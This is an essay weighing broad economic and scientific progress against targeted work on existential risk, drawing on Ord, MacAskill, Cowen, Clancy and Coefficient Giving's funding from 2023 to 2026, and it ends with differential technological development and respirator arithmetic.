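Raising the probability of survival by a fraction p, on the other hand, adds that fraction of the value of the entire future, or p × v × T, where v is the average value of a year and T is the number of years.

Suppose a year is worth 1 unit today and 100 units for nearly all of a million-year future. Advancing progress by one year gains 99 units if the end date stays fixed, and loses 1 unit if it does not. Raising the probability of survival by a millionth gains

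10⁻⁶ × 100 × 1,000,000 = 100 units.

The first and last of these are almost equal, but Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. Advancing the whole world by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year. He doesn't estimate how much effort the safety work would take, so his view of its feasibility is a judgment and doesn't follow from the equations.

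The loss of 1 unit assumes that catastrophe arrives at a fixed stage of development, so it leaves out state risk. Ord allows for this and says an advance that skips some risk could be good. His framework therefore leaves the case for growth open, but shows that over a long future the case has to depend on how growth affects survival or values, because getting good things sooner is worth comparatively little. When *The Precipice* came out, Ord said he didn't know whether faster growth would be good or bad on balance, and expected its effect to be small compared with direct work on existential risk.

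Making every future year 1% better would be worth as much as increasing the probability of survival by 1%. Like Beckstead, Ord worries that later generations would probably have made such improvements anyway, unless values or institutions are about to become fixed.

### MacAskill on stagnation and lock-in

That possibility is central to *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. MacAskill wants longtermists both to prevent extinction and to improve the values that guide the future.

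He also takes stagnation seriously. Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so steady progress needs more and more researchers, but falling birth rates will eventually reduce their number. If progress stopped after people had learned to engineer pandemics but before they had good defenses, the world would be stuck with that state risk. As in the growth models, the argument is weaker if most of the danger comes from future inventions. It is compatible with Ord's result, because escaping a long period of danger does more than make the same future arrive sooner.

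AI could end stagnation by doing the research itself, so that progress no longer depended on the number of human researchers. It could also make values permanent, because software doesn't age and its owners can copy it exactly. A government that relied on AI to enforce its aims might keep them in place long after its founders died. The technology most likely to restart growth may therefore also determine whose values last, which is a reason to care how people develop it as well as how soon it arrives.

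Greaves and Tarsney doubt that trying to improve values is a good bet. Talented people have pushed values and institutions in competing directions for thousands of years, and there is no clear mechanism that would make any improvement last. AI might provide one, but the field would still be just as crowded, and the same mechanism could preserve bad values as well as good ones.

### MacAskill and Cowen

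Tyler Cowen interviewed MacAskill shortly before the book came out, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). MacAskill argued that growth has to level off. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the world economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, but he said there are only 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light-years. He therefore prioritized preventing extinction and improving values, since their effects could last for all time.

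Cowen replied that growth now produces better institutions, which reduce existential risk. He said countries with poor growth records don't seem to have institutions that could fight off a real threat to humanity. MacAskill had more sympathy for this argument, but he wanted to focus less on growth itself and promote everything that had accompanied success over the past 200 years, including innovation, democracy, cooperation and trust. He compared specific longtermist projects to trying to beat the market. He thought longtermists probably could beat it, but that at some margin longtermism turns into "building a flourishing society".

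They differed more over prediction. Cowen said he knew nobody who was good at predicting foreign policy, even two years ahead. MacAskill conceded that in a century people might well see today's fears about AI and bioweapons the way he sees John Stuart Mill's fear that Britain would run out of coal. He took this as a reason to do robustly good things, such as increasing the number of careful and altruistic thinkers. But he thought people now have much better evidence than Mill did, and that such rapid technological change cannot last, which makes the present a plausible time to have unusual influence.

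Cowen also doubted that the calculations apply at this scale. He described a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it all. The expected value is positive, but Cowen would refuse. He thinks utilitarian reasoning works for questions like rent control but not for the whole of humanity. MacAskill was also inclined to refuse, but he suspected the problem was how the theory weighs probabilities against value, and he saw no reason why large numbers alone should make the reasoning fail. If Cowen is right, multiplying a one-in-a-million change by a million-year future proves little. Work on AI could still be a priority, since a risk as high as Ord's 1 in 10 matters greatly to people already alive.

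Patrick Collison, who launched progress studies with Cowen, took no part in this conversation. He has served on the board of the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, but that doesn't show how he would weigh growth against work on AI risk.

### Representing future people

Some reforms fall between general progress and work on a single danger. "Longtermist Institutional Reform", a chapter by the philosopher Tyler John and MacAskill, proposed four ways to make governments look further ahead: research institutes inside government, assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber for future generations.

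Suppose a government is considering whether to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. The companies would pay now, but many of the people protected are not yet born and can't vote or lobby. A lottery picks ordinary citizens for an assembly, which hears from biologists and the companies and then makes a recommendation on behalf of future generations. The members can support the checks without worrying about re-election. The same assembly could later take up a danger that nobody has thought of yet, which is the advantage of broad work. But its members would still be guessing what later generations want, and the government could ignore their recommendations.

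Governments can also abolish such bodies. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after a single five-year term. Even an institution that survives may not be ready for a crisis. Ord had thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but felt that both fell short during COVID-19. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had faded over decades without a comparable crisis.

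There is better evidence that training improves individual judgment. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. However, most of the questions could be answered within about a year, and a government would still have to act on the forecasts.

Preventing war between great powers may be the strongest case for this middle ground. Ord suggested in 2020 that removing the threat of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of the century's existential risk. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is more than 1.5 percentage points, over ten times his figure for nuclear war alone. This estimate is as subjective as his others, but by his own figures, peace, a classic broad goal, is a serious competitor to targeted work.

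### Whether anyone can influence the long run

In June 2024, Collier and Crawford debated the wider dispute in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, which promotes progress studies, reported a common reaction to longtermism among his colleagues: "You have absolutely no idea what the long-term future holds". On this view, nobody can control their influence on the future either, and it is better to give no probability when there are too many unknowns. Crawford also thinks that progress is fragile. Most inventive periods were short, and he sees signs that the current one has been slowing for about 50 years. He says effective altruists tend to treat progress as almost unstoppable and so worry mainly about its dangers.

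Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, defended effective altruism but said she was not a longtermist. She agreed that she had no idea what the world would look like in a million years, but argued that technologies that may arrive in the next few decades could greatly affect the course of civilization. She said that arguments about AI risk mostly extrapolate from today's systems to how they might perform over the next few years or decades. She thought that refusing to give any odds would imply that we can't say whether AI is more likely to transform the world soon or to hardly change it for centuries, which she didn't believe.

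Her answer works for extinction, because someone who prevents it in 2040 doesn't need to know what happens in 3040, though they do need to think the future is worth having. It works less well for attempts to shape values or institutions over many centuries, because their success depends on what later people do.

Collier also proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing everything. Crawford accepted the idea but said that he heard far more support for it in the abstract than analysis of what to do in a particular field. He thought that without such analysis, the idea easily turns into calls to halt progress. Collier recalled that Nick Bostrom, when he introduced the idea, had thought that people might need to build advanced AI sooner to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology.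 Crawford took this as an example of how hard prediction is. Both supported far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet that may kill airborne germs without harming people. Collier's side wants it mainly to protect against engineered pandemics, and Crawford hopes it will nearly eliminate everyday respiratory disease.

Greaves and Tarsney show how much longtermists can concede to Crawford. They define minimal longtermism as the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct much more effort to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, and that the far future should determine nearly every decision, even if over half of world output already went towards improving it. They think the standard argument supports only the minimal view. Beyond work on existential risk, they find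 space settlement and investing money for later altruists to spend the most promising options. They are unconvinced by the case for growth, partly because faster growth could bring advanced AI before the values of the governments and companies building it have had time to improve.

They also describe a future in which returns to AI safety research and arms-control negotiations fall quickly, so a small fraction of world output pays for all the direct work worth doing. The best remaining ways to reduce the same risks would then be good government, a strong economy, and a free and well-educated public.

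## 2023 to 2026: how faster AI progress moved money and opinion

Broad work usually takes decades to have much effect. Suppose a reform raises a country's growth rate from 1% to 2% a year. After five years its people are about 5% richer than they would have been, and after 50 years about 64% richer. If the most dangerous period starts in five years, nearly all of that wealth arrives too late to pay for protection. Better schools take even longer to help, because their first pupils won't run laboratories or ministries for a generation.

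Targeted work gets easier as a danger approaches. In 2013, people worried about advanced AI had to reason about machines that nobody had built. Researchers can now run experiments on capable models, watch a safeguard fail and try another. So short AI timelines (estimates that AI will soon become highly capable) strengthen the case for targeted work over broad work.

Some targeted work also takes years to produce results. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a students' side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The project's first cohort had five fellows. Now called MATS, it trains several cohorts of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who expected to have only two years would have had little reason to make that grant.

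Forecasters disagree about how soon highly capable AI will arrive. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. But in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) found that even assuming AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected it to take until 2050.

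Some organizations acted before there was agreement. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well.

### Open Philanthropy's early choices

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had to choose between funding broad improvement and funding targeted risk reduction. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization in its early years, doubted that caring about the far future meant putting catastrophic risks first.

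Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, accepted that most of the good a donor does may come through effects on later generations. But he thought donors who saw no good opportunity to make an enormous difference should make a smaller, "robustly positive" one, even if they couldn't trace how it would help the far future. He noted that the people behind the steam engine had fairly immediate aims, and he knew of few great benefits that had come from acting on speculative arguments about the distant future. People doing practical work also learn more, because they find out quickly whether it is succeeding.

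The historical comparison is weak evidence because hardly anyone before the twentieth century had tried to prevent a specific existential risk. The point about learning is stronger, but it depends on how much feedback targeted work can get, which has changed as AI has improved. Karnofsky also expected to take more long shots as his team learned more, and the team was already investigating catastrophic risks.

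By 2017 Open Philanthropy had chosen AI and pandemics as its priorities among those risks, and Beckstead worked there as a program officer. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin 2017), he said he had moved towards targeted work. He had once suspected that better-informed people had a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed, but he had never heard one. He also thought broad work was less neglected, because every company that wants to succeed already pushes for growth. In his view, people should favor targeted work if they think they can anticipate some of the future's dangers, and broad work if they find the future mostly unforeseeable.

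In 2013 Beckstead had no settled view on whether faster growth was safe, but by 2017 he guessed that it was, because prosperity seemed to make people more willing to compromise and moving faster would shorten the time spent exposed to dangers such as nuclear war. He was less sure if AI might arrive within a couple of decades, since the world would then have less time to prepare, but that was not his main expectation at the time.

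### Clancy's estimate of the returns to science

Anyone who pays to speed up science has to ask whether faster science is safe. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this for biology. He left out the risks from AI itself, partly because most AI progress happens in companies, not in the academic institutions that such funding would improve.

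He compared the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. The pause somewhat reduces people's income and health. It also delays the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer deadly pandemics, by a year. He estimates that this period will start around 2038.

His simplest version imagines a parent whose child is born just as the dangerous period begins. Let d be the extra chance each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of that risk. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born either, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefit is that the grandchild's life goes about 0.125% better because of higher income and 0.261% better because of improved health. The two sides balance when

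2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19% a year.

In a more realistic model, where medical progress gradually slows, the break-even point is about 0.13%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range questions, debated existential risks. He calculated that the superforecasters' answers implied an extra risk of 0.0021% a year and the experts' answers 0.0385%, both well below the break-even point. In the realistic model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

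So far this leaves out extinction. It also gives the distant future little weight, because Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on how valuable the future after such a change would be. His results imply that a year of science is worth roughly 0.03 years of the whole world's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of about 0.00016% a year, so faster science stops being worthwhile if that future is worth more than

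0.03 / 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years

of present wellbeing. With the experts' figure of about 0.023% a year, the threshold is only 95 years. Beckstead's estimate of 10 billion expected years is far above both. A longtermist who accepts it gets little help from the figures of 68 and 48, and needs to know whether faster science raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

Clancy gave a 25% chance that the experts were right about the danger, a 50% chance that slowing science could still delay it, and a 50% chance that faster science would not also bring protection sooner:

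25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%.

He therefore thought it over 90% likely that faster science was good, and recommended pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He was reluctant to multiply the 6% by the value of the future because he distrusted models so far removed from experience. Doing so would not have settled the matter, because by his own numbers there is at least as large a chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the danger, and he did not estimate which effect would be larger.

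Clancy preferred the superforecasters partly because of track records. In one earlier exercise, specialists' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one took place. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in March 2026 that specialists had recently predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though most people in both groups had expected slower gains. This weakens the case for trusting generalists over specialists by default, although accuracy about AI benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy about pandemics.

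### Where the money went

Berger had spent most of his career there on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, and it didn't. By March 2026 he found that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. Even so, he warned that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it might prioritize building new organizations.

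According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and by September were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Another $10 million went towards an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it.

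One reason for the increase was short timelines, and the other was that the AI boom was likely to create many new donors, whose money Coefficient Giving wanted organizations to be ready to use. The second reason applies to other causes too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a $1 billion commitment, part of a one-off surge, to the global health programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. The funder also lowered its standard for such grants, from about 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone on a comfortable income to about 1,000 times. Its growing budget let it expand funding for both AI work and global health.

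Growth got a smaller share of the money than AI. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, roughly two-fifths of it to AI and biosecurity. That year it also launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund. Even if spent within a year, the whole fund would have equaled only about a third of that year's AI commitments. The fund's staff do not need longtermism to justify their work. The calculator in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a simplified version of their method, projects a policy's effects over 300 years and converts them into an equivalent amount of cash today. That period is long enough to capture large gains in living standards, but it leaves out nearly all of the future in Beckstead's calculations.

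The surge also weakens the argument from neglectedness. One funder's AI commitments in 2026 are about ten times Ord's estimate of what the whole world spent on reducing existential risk in 2020. If returns diminish in the way Greaves and Tarsney discuss, a tenfold increase in funding makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable, unless the work has become more productive. Berger thinks it has, because better models made experiments on AI safety more tractable. By early 2025, money and talent had replaced a lack of useful research approaches as the main constraints. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year. Broad work still receives vastly more money than targeted work.

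### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen drew a different conclusion from the speed of AI progress. In a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", he argued that nobody can predict where a change this large will lead, just as nobody could have predicted the effects of the printing press. He considered extinction one of many remote possibilities and thought people should not let it dominate their thinking merely because someone can describe it. He also thought that rivals such as China would build AI whatever the United States did, and he wanted the United States to go ahead.

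The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen was moving from "we can't predict this" to "it will be fine", even though an unpredictable outcome could also be bad. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh adds that uncertainty is a reason for more prevention when a mistake would be final, because nobody could learn from it.

This seems right about extinction, but uncertainty also makes it hard to know which precautions would work. A rule written for one kind of AI may be useless against the next, as Ord's experience with game-playing systems suggests. The uncertainty Cowen describes is therefore a reason to prefer measures that people can reverse or adapt, such as testing models and keeping the ability to shut them down, over detailed rules based on a single forecast. His point about China would matter even if everyone agreed about the danger.

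### Survival is not the only target

Since 2025, MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, have argued that longtermists should not make reducing existential risk their only aim. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Let P be that probability and K the value of the future if there is no catastrophe, with subscript 0 for the world without some action and 1 for the world with it. The action's value is

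(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from making survival more likely, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse.

Suppose small terrorist groups could soon build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. With K₀ set at 1, the gain from survival is 0.01 and the loss from worse government is 0.05, so the world government does more harm than good, even though it would be the right choice under Bostrom's rule.

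Beckstead had pointed out that little besides survival would matter if every decent civilization ended up close to the best achievable state, and Bostrom has suggested that many would. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the example of an immortal dictator, who could create a society of almost any quality and might refuse to find out what is morally right. The example shows that middling futures are possible, but not that anyone today can make them much better.

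MacAskill's recent argument relies on human-level AI, which could lead people to settle some questions permanently this century, such as who holds power, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. Governments could write expiry dates into treaties on these subjects, or ban claims on space resources for a time, so that later generations could decide again. These are targeted interventions, since each aims at a particular decision with foreseeable effects. The argument therefore gives longtermists more things to target, but adds little to the case for promoting general economic growth. It depends on AI arriving fairly soon and making decisions hard to undo. If neither happens, later generations can correct the mistakes themselves.

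In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a case closer to traditional broad work. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, better institutions may have time to help even if models improve very fast. Their view is less reassuring about a sudden catastrophe, which might happen before organizations adapt.

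### Choosing what to speed up

Resilience depends partly on which technologies arrive first, which is why Bostrom proposed differential technological development in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He wanted defenses against self-replicating nanotechnology, for instance, to be in place before many groups could use it as a weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, revived the idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and applied it to biology, computer security, physical protection and the spread of false information. He favored defenses that do not put a central authority in charge, since that authority could itself become dangerous.

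In the same May 2026 lecture, Leigh explained why markets won't produce this order on their own. In his model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defenses. A company can sell a more powerful model and keep the profits, but much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to its rivals and to people not yet born. Companies therefore invest too much in dangerous capability and too little in defenses. Leigh concludes that governments should worry more about the composition of innovation than about its overall amount. He describes an economy in which protection lags behind other progress, unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner's balanced case, where it speeds up along with everything else.

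Jason Crawford had complained that people rarely work this idea out for a particular field. Elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, are a good case to try it on. Berger's letter lists such equipment among the four priorities of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. Respirators filter the air regardless of which germ is in it, so people can stockpile them before anyone knows what the next pandemic will be.

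Suppose an engineered virus spreads as easily as measles, with each case infecting 12 others, and a respirator prevents 95% of the infections its wearer would otherwise catch. If everyone wore one at every exposure, each case would infect

12 × 0.05 = 0.6 people,

and the outbreak would shrink. But people take masks off to eat and sleep. If respirators covered only 80% of exposures, each case would infect

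12 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 2.9 people,

and the outbreak would keep growing. Respirators alone probably wouldn't stop such a virus. They could still keep nurses, power-station staff and food workers on the job while everyone else stayed at home and scientists developed a vaccine.

A respirator is also hard to misuse, although attackers with their own stockpile might feel safer releasing a virus. Many other defenses are dual-use, meaning they can protect or harm. Software that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system helps people design both vaccines and viruses, and so does faster DNA synthesis. For about $100,000, researchers have already rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered.

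In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort useful science from harmful science. He wrote, in a passage Clancy quotes, that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military research secret worked for perhaps half a decade at most. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. Briefly delaying a dangerous technology does little good over a century, but the delay could be enough if better defenses arrive during it.

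AI safety research can be dual-use too. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but it also makes it a better product, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful successor.
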